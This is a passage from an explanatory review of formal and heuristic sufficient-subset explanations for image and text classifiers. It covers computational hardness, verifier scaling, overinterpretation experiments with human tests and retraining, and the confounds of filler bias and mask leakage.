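Finding a subset that is nearly the smallest is also hard in the worst case. For the baseline and probabilistic versions, Bassan, Eliav and Gur show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> of the smallest size, where *n* is the number of features and ε is any positive number, however small. Returning the entire input already achieves a factor of *n*, so an efficient method can guarantee hardly anything better. These results concern worst-case networks and don't predict how long a heuristic takes on an ordinary one.

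If sufficiency is robust, a minimal subset is much easier to find than a smallest one. Adding a feature to a robustly sufficient subset only shrinks the set of fillings, so the larger subset is also sufficient. Because of this property, called monotonicity, a search can go through the features once, dropping each one whose removal keeps the guarantee, without returning to those it kept. The result is minimal, meaning that it contains no smaller sufficient subset. The SIS procedure cannot guarantee this, because baseline sufficiency is not monotone.

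Finding the smallest robust subset is hard because features interact. Neural additive models avoid this by giving each feature its own small network and adding up the outputs, so the number of guarantee checks grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) shows that this advantage disappears once each small network can read several features. Finding the smallest robust subset is then Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard again, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per network.

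They also identify an exception in which the checks stay manageable, when the features fall into small groups that never interact with one another. On nine tabular datasets, with pairs of features interacting inside such groups, their method found smaller subsets on average than greedy searches did. For German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the smallest subsets averaged 31% of the features, compared with 66% for a greedy search in a fixed order and 55% for one that ordered features by sensitivity. In practice, a minimal subset can therefore be much larger than the smallest one.

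### When an extra feature makes a subset insufficient

Probabilistic sufficiency is not monotone, as the bank's rule shows. The program lets through a small, unconfirmed payment, the input (0, 0). With no features fixed, 55% of payments go through. Fixing x2 at its true value, 0, lowers this to 50%, because only small payments go through without confirmation. The missing confirmation is true of this payment, but it makes the program's decision less likely. For δ = 0.52, the empty set is therefore sufficient but {x2} is not.

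Like the SIS procedure, a search that tests only single removals can therefore miss a smaller sufficient subset. Bassan and colleagues recount in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that even a minimal δ-sufficient subset is NP-hard to find for a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a short series of tests and is usually considered easy to interpret. Izza and colleagues found that this matters less in practice. For decision trees, they quickly compute subsets from which no single feature can be removed, and most of these turn out to be minimal, with no smaller sufficient subset inside them.

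The 2026 paper also proves that monotonicity returns if one averages over all inputs. Fixing another feature can make the decision harder to predict in a single case, but not on average. For the bank's rule, the chance that two payments with the same fixed features get the same decision is 0.505 with nothing fixed and 0.55 with x2 fixed.

This makes it efficient to find a minimal subset for the whole model, even a neural network, if a fixed collection of examples serves as the distribution. Finding one for a single input remains NP-hard under the same conditions. But a subset chosen by averaging over inputs contains the same features for every input. That suits tables, where a column always has the same meaning, much better than photographs, where an object can appear anywhere.

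### How far guarantees scale

A robust guarantee needs a verifier, a program that proves facts about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. A common method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. If the first feature may take any value from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features are robustly sufficient.

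Their method, abstraction and refinement, speeds this up by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network gives wider ranges that contain all the original's outputs, so anything proved with it also holds for the original. In the toy example, merging three hidden units into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59, which do not overlap. When the second feature may vary as well, the ranges become 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap and so cannot show whether the third feature alone is sufficient. The method then refines the network by splitting one unit off again. The ranges narrow to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, proving that the third feature alone is sufficient.

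*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Two pixels that are each dispensable alone may be indispensable together, so *FAME* calculates an upper limit on each pixel's possible effect on the decision and frees a group only if the total of these limits is too small to change it. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from one test to the next and tested the largest network of the three groups.

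| Source | Network | Images | ε | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | 7 hidden layers of 200 units | MNIST | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | 2 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected hidden layer | GTSRB | 0.01 | 2 hours 51 minutes |
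| Boumazouza and colleagues | small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.05 | 6 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | small convolutional network | GTSRB | 0.01 | 7 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | CNN-7: 7 layers, 17.2 million parameters | MNIST | 0.25 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | CNN-7: 7 layers, 17.2 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 1 hour 49 minutes |

The times are not directly comparable, because the networks, computers, values of ε and guarantees differ. *FAME*'s times are for subsets that are certain to be sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. An exact final stage removes those pixels and raises the times to 34 seconds and 2 minutes 18 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network with connections that skip layers. They used the small ResNet-2B on CIFAR-10.

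The CNN-7 figures come from only three images per dataset and use a relaxed definition. Under the standard definition, a pixel stays in the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. Computing explanations this way took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and every pixel in them was there because of a timeout. De Palma and colleagues instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later tests. On MNIST, the explanations then averaged 457 of the 784 pixels. For 207 of these, the verifier had found an altered image that changed the decision, and the other 249 or so were undecided. A certified subset may therefore be large more because of the verifier's limits than because the network relies on that many pixels.

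CNN-7 was also a favourable case, since its developers had trained it to withstand small changes, which makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues describe networks of this size as small compared with those used in many real applications, and their method covers only ReLU networks. Larger images add to the difficulty because a verifier may have to test pixels one at a time. An ImageNet photograph at the size Carter and colleagues used has 89,401 pixels, 114 times as many as an MNIST digit. For networks that process such images, researchers still mostly have to rely on a fixed baseline.

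## Image and text classifiers that decide from meaningless fragments

A fixed baseline is enough to measure how little of an input a model needs, though it doesn't show what the model does with the rest. Feng and colleagues measured this for text in 2018, and Carter and colleagues measured it for photographs in a 2021 conference paper on overinterpretation. Both groups found that a few words or pixels usually preserved the model's decision, and they tested whether people could make sense of the fragments. Their models were standard at the time but are now old, and later researchers have repeated parts of both studies on newer designs.

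### Fifty pixels of a small photograph

Each photograph in CIFAR-10 belongs to one of ten classes, such as ship, bird or airplane. Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns and combine them layer by layer. ResNet20 has 0.27 million adjustable parameters, ResNet18 has 11.2 million and VGG16 has 14.7 million. They trained five copies of each, starting from different random values.

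They first ran the SIS search with a confidence threshold of 0.99. Depending on the network, between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 test images reached this threshold when shown in full. On average, about 25 pixels of such an image were enough to stay above it. To compare accuracy on the whole test set, they also reduced every image to the 51 pixels (5%) that the search masked last.

| Network | Average SIS, share of image | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on selected 5% | Accuracy on random 5% |
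|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
| VGG16 | 2.18% | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

With randomly chosen pixels, the networks did no better than blind guessing, so the choice of pixels matters a great deal. The search is designed to preserve whatever label the network gave the full image, right or wrong, so a dog misclassified as a cat should remain a "cat" when reduced. Accuracy on the fragments therefore equals accuracy on the full images whenever the search succeeds, and the close match between the two means that it nearly always succeeded with 51 pixels.

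The networks were also slightly more confident about the fragments than about the full photographs, by an average of 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. Part of this increase arises because the search favours fragments with high scores. Still, if missing pixels counted as missing evidence, confidence should have fallen with 95% of the image gone.

A confidence threshold of 0.99 might mean little if the networks are overconfident. Carter and colleagues therefore adjusted one network of each kind with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. The average subset grew from 2.36% to 2.94% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.53% to 3.54% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.26%, but only 23 test images still reached the threshold. General overconfidence therefore doesn't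 explain the small subsets of the two ResNets. But temperature scaling lowers confidence on ordinary images and fragments alike, so it can't correct overconfidence specific to fragments.

The team also examined a network that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. Earlier work had suggested that such networks rely on more meaningful features, but this one also classified images confidently from fragments that looked meaningless. The team reported only example images for this network, without an average subset size or a human test. The examples show that adversarial training doesn't prevent overinterpretation, but not whether it reduces it.

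### What people make of the pixels

To test whether the fragments were meaningless, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. Their networks had classified all of these images correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw each image three times, with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of its pixels, and had to choose one of the ten classes each time. They saw no practice examples.

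| Pixels shown | Average human accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 40.0% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 68.2% | 3.6 points |

People classify about 94% of full CIFAR-10 images correctly. Four volunteers are too few to estimate precisely how well people classify fragments. Treating the volunteers as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of 12% to 27% for average accuracy on the 5% fragments. Even 27% is far below the networks' accuracy of more than 90%, so a larger sample would be very unlikely to change the main finding.

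The interval also lies above the 10% expected from guessing, so the fragments were not entirely meaningless. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped, since blue pixels can indicate sky and so an airplane, a ship or a bird. The sample is too small to show which classes or kinds of fragment people can read. The rise from 19.2% to 68.2% may also be partly due to practice, because everyone saw the smallest fragments first and then saw the same photographs with more pixels. The test measures what people recognise at first sight, without training. Someone who had studied thousands of labelled fragments, as a network trained on fragments has, might do better.

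### Training new networks on the fragments

The fragments might carry real information about the label, or they might trigger a quirk of one trained network. To find out, Carter and colleagues used one trained network of each kind to reduce all the training and test images to 5% of their pixels. They trained new networks from scratch on the reduced training images, with the correct labels, and scored them on the reduced test images. For comparison, they trained other networks on randomly chosen pixels. They did the same for ImageNet, the larger collection, with 10% of the pixels. The table shows how each network scored on the same kind of image it was trained on.

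| Dataset and network | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.21% | 71.37% | 64.53% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.13% | 65.71% | 55.70% |

On CIFAR-10, new networks trained on only 51 selected pixels per image were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these fragments are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, but other researchers dispute this because the choice of pixels may itself reveal the label.

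A network trained only on full images classifies another network's fragments much less accurately than that other network does. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% fragments with 94.8% accuracy. On the same fragments, a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8%, while a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the labels, and that each network happens to learn some of them.

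New networks could still learn from fragments that a network of a different design had selected. A ResNet20 trained on ResNet18's fragments reached 94.88% accuracy, higher than the 92.52% that ResNet20 networks achieve on full photographs. The selection thus seems to pass on some of the better network's ability.

When Carter and colleagues gave full test images to the networks trained on selected fragments, accuracy was only 21.0% for ResNet20, 20.9% for ResNet18 and 41.6% for VGG16. They point out that full images are very unlike anything these networks saw in training. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the claim that the fragments contain what the original networks use, because a rule that works on the fragments mostly fails when the other pixels are present.

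### Larger photographs

Carter and colleagues tested an existing ImageNet network, Inception v3, using their faster gradient search and a confidence threshold of 0.9. The network reached that threshold on 23,080 of the 50,000 validation images when given the whole image. For these images, an average of 9.14% of the pixels, or about 8,200, was enough to keep confidence at the threshold. The average ranged by class from 1.1% for bearskins, the tall fur hats worn by guardsmen, to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

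In a picture of a pizza, the pixels sufficient for the network's classification lay mostly along the edge of the plate and on the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign they lay in the sky. The researchers warn that such a network might mistake other round objects on tables for pizza.

Some of these examples fit the definition of overinterpretation better than others. A person can recognise bamboo and understand why it suggests a panda, so it is closer to an ordinary background shortcut. A patch of sky is a better example, because it gives almost no evidence of whether the picture contains a traffic light. The pixels also lay mainly along the borders of the photographs, although the search method may have caused this. The human test covered only CIFAR-10, so the claim that the ImageNet fragments are meaningless rests on how they looked to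 the researchers.

The retraining results are also weaker on ImageNet. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on selected pixels and 64.5% after training on random ones, a gap of 7 points, compared with about 40 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest scores, was slightly higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). A tenth of an ImageNet photograph has as many pixels as a thumbnail of about 95 by 95, and if those pixels are spread evenly, they may still show the object's outline and colours. The 71.4% is therefore better evidence of redundant information in large photographs than of meaningless patterns.

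The original networks also depended more on the rest of the image than those on CIFAR-10 did. Inception v3 scored 73.9% on its own fragments with 10% of the pixels, close to its 77.2% on full images. But ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 45.1%, and reached only 68.4% with 20% of the pixels. A slower, more thorough search might have found better fragments for it.

### Newer image classifiers

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, have since replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Carter and colleagues applied their gradient search to a transformer with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet and again found small subsets that looked meaningless. However, *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports that the same kind of search can find pixels that make a transformer more than 90% confident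 in a randomly chosen label, such as "gibbon" or "shovel". A sufficient subset therefore may not be what the model used for its original decision.

In the broadest replication, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers of five designs on 1,000 photographs. Their search tool, ReX, repeatedly divides an image into regions, masks different combinations of them, and scores each pixel by how often it appears in combinations that keep the label. It then adds pixels to a blank image, highest score first, until the network's original top label returns. ReX sets no confidence threshold, so the network may label the final fragment with low confidence.

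| Design | Average share of image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network | 5–8% |
| EVA, a very large vision transformer | 5–7% |
| ViT, the original vision transformer | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

The newest and most accurate designs thus needed the least of the image. Kelly and colleagues call such models "myopic" and conclude that larger models tend to need fewer pixels. The evidence that size is the cause is weak, because the designs also differ in their training methods and data, and within the ViT family the two "huge" models needed more of the image than the "large" one.

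The size of the subset depends heavily on the search method. ReX needed 23.9% of the image for Inception v3, whereas Carter and colleagues needed only 9.1% for the same architecture, even though they also required 90% confidence. The two studies used different photographs, and Carter's group excluded those the network was unsure about, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. ReX's subsets are probably much larger than necessary.

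The fragments again varied between models. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two fragments. Between the best models of each design, the coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical fragments. On a picture of a seashell, ResNet152 used a region that shared no pixels with one of the other models' fragments. On another picture, EVA and a ConvNeXt model used very similar pixels, but one labeled the picture "home theater" and the other "television".

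Kelly and colleagues confirm that modern classifiers can keep their decisions when little of the image remains, but they don't show that the remaining fragments are meaningless. They did not test people, and they note that in earlier studies ReX's fragments almost always lay inside or overlapped the object that people had outlined. In one example, several models labelled a grey fox "hyena" from pixels on its body, without the black-striped tail that helps people identify grey foxes. A fox's body is weak but meaningful evidence for "hyena".

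Kawano and colleagues found the same recognisable parts in other photographs that a ResNet-101 had labelled "Egyptian cat" as they had in the first photograph of a cat. The left and right eyes and ears were repeatedly enough for the label. A convolutional network can therefore have both sufficient subsets that people understand and ones that they don't.

### Questions cut to two words

Feng and colleagues studied three tasks and shortened only one part of each input. In SQuAD, they shortened a question about a paragraph, and in VQA, a question about a photograph. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral), and they shortened the hypothesis.

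Only about two words were left on average, but the models' confidence fell just slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. The VQA model, asked "What color is the flower?" about a photograph, answered "yellow" with a confidence of 0.83. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.82 when the question was cut to "flower?". In an SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis says that two men are dancing there. The model called this a contradiction with a confidence of 0.98. It still did so with a confidence of 0.71 when only "dancing" was left of the hypothesis, although that word agrees with the premise.

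For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of paid online workers answered the originals, and another group answered the shortened versions. Other workers saw an original with two shortened versions of equal length and chose the version they preferred. One version came from input reduction, and the other had words deleted at random.

| Task | Human score, original | Human score, shortened | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
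|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. By design, the models give the same answers to the shortened texts as to the originals, so they were always right on these examples.

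People did far worse on the shortened questions in SQuAD and VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy fell steeply for entailment, moderately for contradiction and hardly at all for neutral. "Neutral" is a reasonable answer when the hypothesis contains almost no information, so workers who chose it by default would have done well on the neutral examples and badly on entailment. Averaged over the three labels, people still got 47% right, compared with 33% for guessing, so the shortened hypotheses provided some evidence, though it was weak.

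People's preferences are mostly close to 50%, which means they found the words left after input reduction about as arbitrary as randomly chosen ones. VQA is the exception, with 61.6% in favour of input reduction, perhaps because a single noun such as "flower" at least indicates what to look at in the picture.

### The Broncos question and the case for overconfidence

The first word deleted from the question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl was the team's name, and without it the question can't be answered. Yet the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and its confidence in where the answer ends fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. A question missing one word is still quite similar to those the model trained on, so the strangeness of the input can't fully explain the model's high confidence.

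The model may have relied on the paragraph's wording, which says that the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, while the Panthers "used" a practice facility at San Jose State. A model that only looks for a place name after a form of the verb "practice" would find Stanford without the team's name.

Feng and colleagues give a more general explanation. Standard training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the correct answer on real examples. It includes no unanswerable questions and never rewards uncertainty, so the model doesn't learn to lower its confidence when a question loses its meaning. On this account, "Broncos" counts as unimportant because the model's confidence doesn't respond to its removal, and the same insensitivity allows words to be removed until almost nothing is left.

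Overfitting does not explain this overconfidence. Networks that train for too long can learn to give extreme scores without becoming more accurate, but when the researchers ran input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data, the early versions behaved much like the final one. The researchers conclude that models need a different training objective that explicitly rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs.

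The second problem they identify is that a word's importance changes as other words are removed. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the removal of just one other word. Input reduction can therefore remove a word that the model relied on one step earlier, which helps explain how a method that always removes the least important word can end with words that seem arbitrary.

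The shortened texts led another model to the same prediction more often than the pixel fragments did. When Feng and colleagues gave 50 shortened SNLI examples for each label to a model of a different design, its predictions matched the original model's 81.3% of the time, compared with 26–29% for images. This comparison is rough, because SNLI has three labels and CIFAR-10 has ten. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the text models had learned similar associations between single words and labels, while the image networks had each learned their own.

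### Pre-trained text encoders

DrQA and the other models in the 2018 study learned mostly from the dataset for their task. Soon afterwards, researchers began to use text encoders such as BERT and XLNet, which first learn from large amounts of general text and then train briefly on a particular task. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the experiment with both encoders on six question-answering datasets. They expected the broader training to produce longer, more sensible fragments.

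The original questions averaged between 7.6 and 19 words or word pieces, depending on the dataset, and the shortened ones between 1.1 and 2.7. On SQuAD, BERT's confidence was higher on the shortened question than on the original in 85% of cases. In one example, a question asking for the United Kingdom's last remaining news cinema was shortened to "news", and the model still gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the full question.

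The most common result on SQuAD was an empty question, in 40% of cases. For these examples, the model gave its original answer from the paragraph alone. It makes little sense to ask which words of such a question the model relied on, because the answer is its default for that paragraph. This also helps explain the leftover words in other examples. If the model already favors one phrase in the paragraph, a word or two of the question may be enough to make it choose that phrase.

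Longpre and colleagues tested human readers on 100 examples. The readers' F1 score was 91.2 on the full questions, 41.6 on questions shortened with BERT, 37.6 on those shortened with XLNet and 26.5 on questions with words deleted at random. The researchers conclude that the BERT and XLNet fragments are no easier to understand than DrQA's. Their comparison is not quite sound, because they treat the 31.72 from the 2018 study as the percentage of exactly correct answers, whereas Feng and colleagues report it as an F1 score. By F1, people did somewhat better on the BERT and XLNet fragments than on DrQA's, but the readers in the later study also did better on the full questions. People still lost more than half their score on the shortened questions, while the models' answers stayed the same.

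The fragments were also fairly consistent across models. Longpre and colleagues measured the similarity of two fragments by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Models of the same design trained from different random starts produced fragments with an average similarity of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. Between models of different designs, the average was 26% to 32%. Models trained on different datasets also produced fragments more alike than chance would predict, averaging 31% to 40%.

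They then tested whether a model trained on one dataset could answer questions that a model trained on another had shortened. On average, these fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. This is evidence against the idea that the fragments work because of quirks in a single dataset. However, all six datasets ask the model to mark an answer in a passage, so the fragments may work across them because of something common to that format.

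Longpre and colleagues dispute that overconfidence explains the fragments. Other researchers had found that pre-trained encoders give more reliable confidence scores, including on unfamiliar data, yet the fragments were as short as before. This is good evidence that better confidence scores on average don't solve the problem, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim of Feng and colleagues that models are overconfident about degenerate inputs in particular. BERT was usually more confident about the fragment than about the full question, which rather supports that claim. Longpre and colleagues also found that the surviving words are not random, which overconfidence alone would not explain.

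### Code search and bug reports

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, looked for overinterpretation in models that help programmers. They tested two systems on each of three tasks: finding code that matches a description, writing short summaries of code, and detecting when two bug reports describe the same fault. They either masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the data or reduced it with the SIS procedure.

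Performance changed surprisingly little. DeepCS, a code search system, scored 0.61 without masking and 0.53 with 80% masked, where 1 means the right piece of code always comes first in the results. CodeBERT, a text encoder trained on both code and ordinary language, went from 0.86 to 0.82 when searching Python code, and improved to 0.88 at 40% masking. HINDBR, which detects duplicate bug reports, fell from 96% to 89% accuracy. The researchers report that all changes stayed within 10 percentage points, but some relative losses were large. One summarisation system, for example, fell from 0.17 to 0.10 on one measure. Models trained on SIS fragments also performed nearly as well as those trained on complete data.

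Three general language models, BERT, XLNet and an early version of GPT, gave similar results on eight standard tests of language understanding. On a large sentence-pair task similar to SNLI, for example, XLNet scored 0.90 with 15% masking, 0.91 with 80% masking, and 0.86 with SIS fragments.

The masking experiments are hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about when words were masked. Models such as BERT learn during pre-training by guessing hidden words, normally with 15% of the words hidden, and then see complete sentences when they perform a task. Several of the paper's tables list the masking rate under pre-training, but the text describes masked queries as the models' input. If words were masked only during pre-training, the results would show that a model can learn well from a difficult guessing exercise, but not that it can make decisions from a fifth of its input.

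The SIS results are more relevant, but the main example is not very convincing. The search system still found the right code when the query "Read a text file line by line" was cut to "red" and "lin". Li and colleagues regard these letters as meaningless to people, but the letters come from "read" and "line", which they name as the two most important words in the query. A programmer who knew that some letters were missing might well guess the words.

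The human evidence is also slight. Li and colleagues surveyed five developers, each with more than five years' experience. None could understand the masked queries or identify the code that the fragment "L the ON" referred to. They saw only this fragment in the search task, so their failure is weak evidence of how often programmers could make sense of what remained after masking.

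## Whether the fragments are patterns in the data or products of the method

Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on their pixel fragments, and these networks classified unseen fragments almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole photographs. The researchers infer from this that the fragments are real statistical patterns in the dataset.

Accurate predictions show that the fragments contain information about the labels, but not whether that information came from the photographs or from the search, which used a trained network to choose the pixels. The original network's confidence is also doubtful, because its training included nothing like a fragment.

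### Inputs unlike the training data

If a network has never trained on mostly grey images, its training data do little to determine how it responds to one. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the response then depends partly on the network's random initial weights and its designers' choices. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, someone replaces it with BERT's mask token and records the change in score. Every masked input is identical and absent from the task's training data, so the model's score for it is largely arbitrary. That score still affects the measured importance of every word.

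To estimate how much the unfamiliarity of masked text affects accuracy, Hase and colleagues trained some BERT models on each text twice, once in full and once with 50% to 95% of its words masked at random. When they then masked random words in SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, these models were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones. Much of the accuracy an ordinary model loses under masking can therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words.

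They also searched for the words that best preserved each model's confidence, keeping between 5% and 50% of the text. The table shows how far confidence fell, in percentage points, when only those words remained. A negative number means the model was more confident about the fragment than about the full text.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 |
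| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 |

On SNLI, the ordinary model's confidence in fragments was largely due to unfamiliar inputs, since it fell by 16.92 points once masked texts were familiar. This result is directly relevant to the one-word hypotheses that Feng and colleagues found for the same dataset. On the other four datasets, the fragments remained sufficient. But those datasets pair a document with a question or claim, which the researchers never masked, and nobody tested whether people could understand the fragments. These results therefore show that part of a document can be enough for a model trained on masked texts, but they don't show overinterpretation.

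The transfer results in the overinterpretation study suggest the same problem for images. A second ResNet18 that differed from the first only in its random initialization did far worse on the first one's fragments. If the data determined how a network responds to fragments, the two scores should have been much closer.

Retraining on fragments is a good reply to this objection, because fragments are ordinary inputs for the retrained network. But the results are for a different network, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on fragments may not rely on the same features as one trained on full images.

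### The effect of the filler

A convolutional network classifies the filler that replaces deleted pixels along with the remaining pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were black. These labels describe the pattern of black squares better than they do the worm.

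The same thing happened across ImageNet. Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted the network's predictions towards a few labels, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter blacked out, its predictions had little to do with the photographs.

The bias depends on the architecture. A vision transformer can skip some of an image's patches, so it needs no filler. When Jain and colleagues removed patches this way, a small transformer's answers stayed spread almost evenly over the labels, and when an answer changed, the new one tended to be related to the old one. The transformer that Carter's group tested could not skip the masked pixels, because their search masked scattered pixels rather than whole patches.

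*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) helps to separate the effect of the filler from the loss of information. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Roughly 13 of the 76 points lost were therefore due to missing information, and the other 63 to the ordinary network not having been trained on altered images. The split is approximate because the retrained networks may use different features.

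The networks in the overinterpretation study probably had a strong bias of this kind. Carter and colleagues tested five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 photographs with equal numbers in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When only a random 5% of the pixels remained, all five networks scored exactly 10.00%. Random guessing would typically have made their scores vary by about 0.7 points, so each network probably gave every grey image the same label.

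A bias towards one label makes that label easier to reach with a few pixels and the others harder, which may explain part of the large differences in fragment size between classes. But it can't explain why networks confidently assign all ten labels to fragments on the same grey background. The selected pixels must account for the different labels, though a network may respond to the pattern they form with the background and not just to their colours.

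### Noise images that a classifier can label perfectly

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar filler, but the new classifier can learn to predict the label from which pixels were kept. Suppose someone generates images of random noise and labels each one A or B by tossing a coin, so nothing in an image predicts its label. They then keep only the left half of each A image and the right half of each B image, and paint the rest grey. A new classifier trained on these images can score 100% on further images prepared the same way, because the position of the grey half reveals the label.

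This is mask leakage: the choice of which pixels to keep contains information about the label, whatever values the pixels have. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate its contribution from that of the pixel values. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask, which records the kept positions, and *x′* the image after filling. Their measure is mutual information, *I*, which is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely labels. Then

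*I*(*C*; *x′*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is the total information about the class in the filled image, which limits how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information the image adds when the mask is already known. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would add when the filled image is already known. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, this term is zero and nothing offsets the class information leaked by the mask.

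The table applies the formula to three versions of the noise experiment, with all amounts in bits.

| What remains of each noise image | *I*(*C*; *x′* \| *M*) | *I*(*C*; *M*) | *I*(*C*; *M* \| *x′*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half for A, right half for B, rest grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left half for A, right half for B, rest fresh noise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 random bright pixels for A, 50 random dark ones for B, rest grey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

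Fresh noise hides the mask, so the total falls to zero and a classifier does no better than chance. In the example with bright and dark pixels, the kept positions are random and carry no information about the label, but the selected values reveal it. The formula counts this as information in the pixels, although the original images contained none. A search can therefore leak a label through the values it selects as well as through their positions.

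### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10. They used eight attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a network's decision, and turned the scores into black-and-white masks. A ResNet-18 trained on these masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the best method, compared with 85% for full images. A small second network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had the fixed filler value, so the masks could be recovered from the filled images and the mitigator was close to zero.

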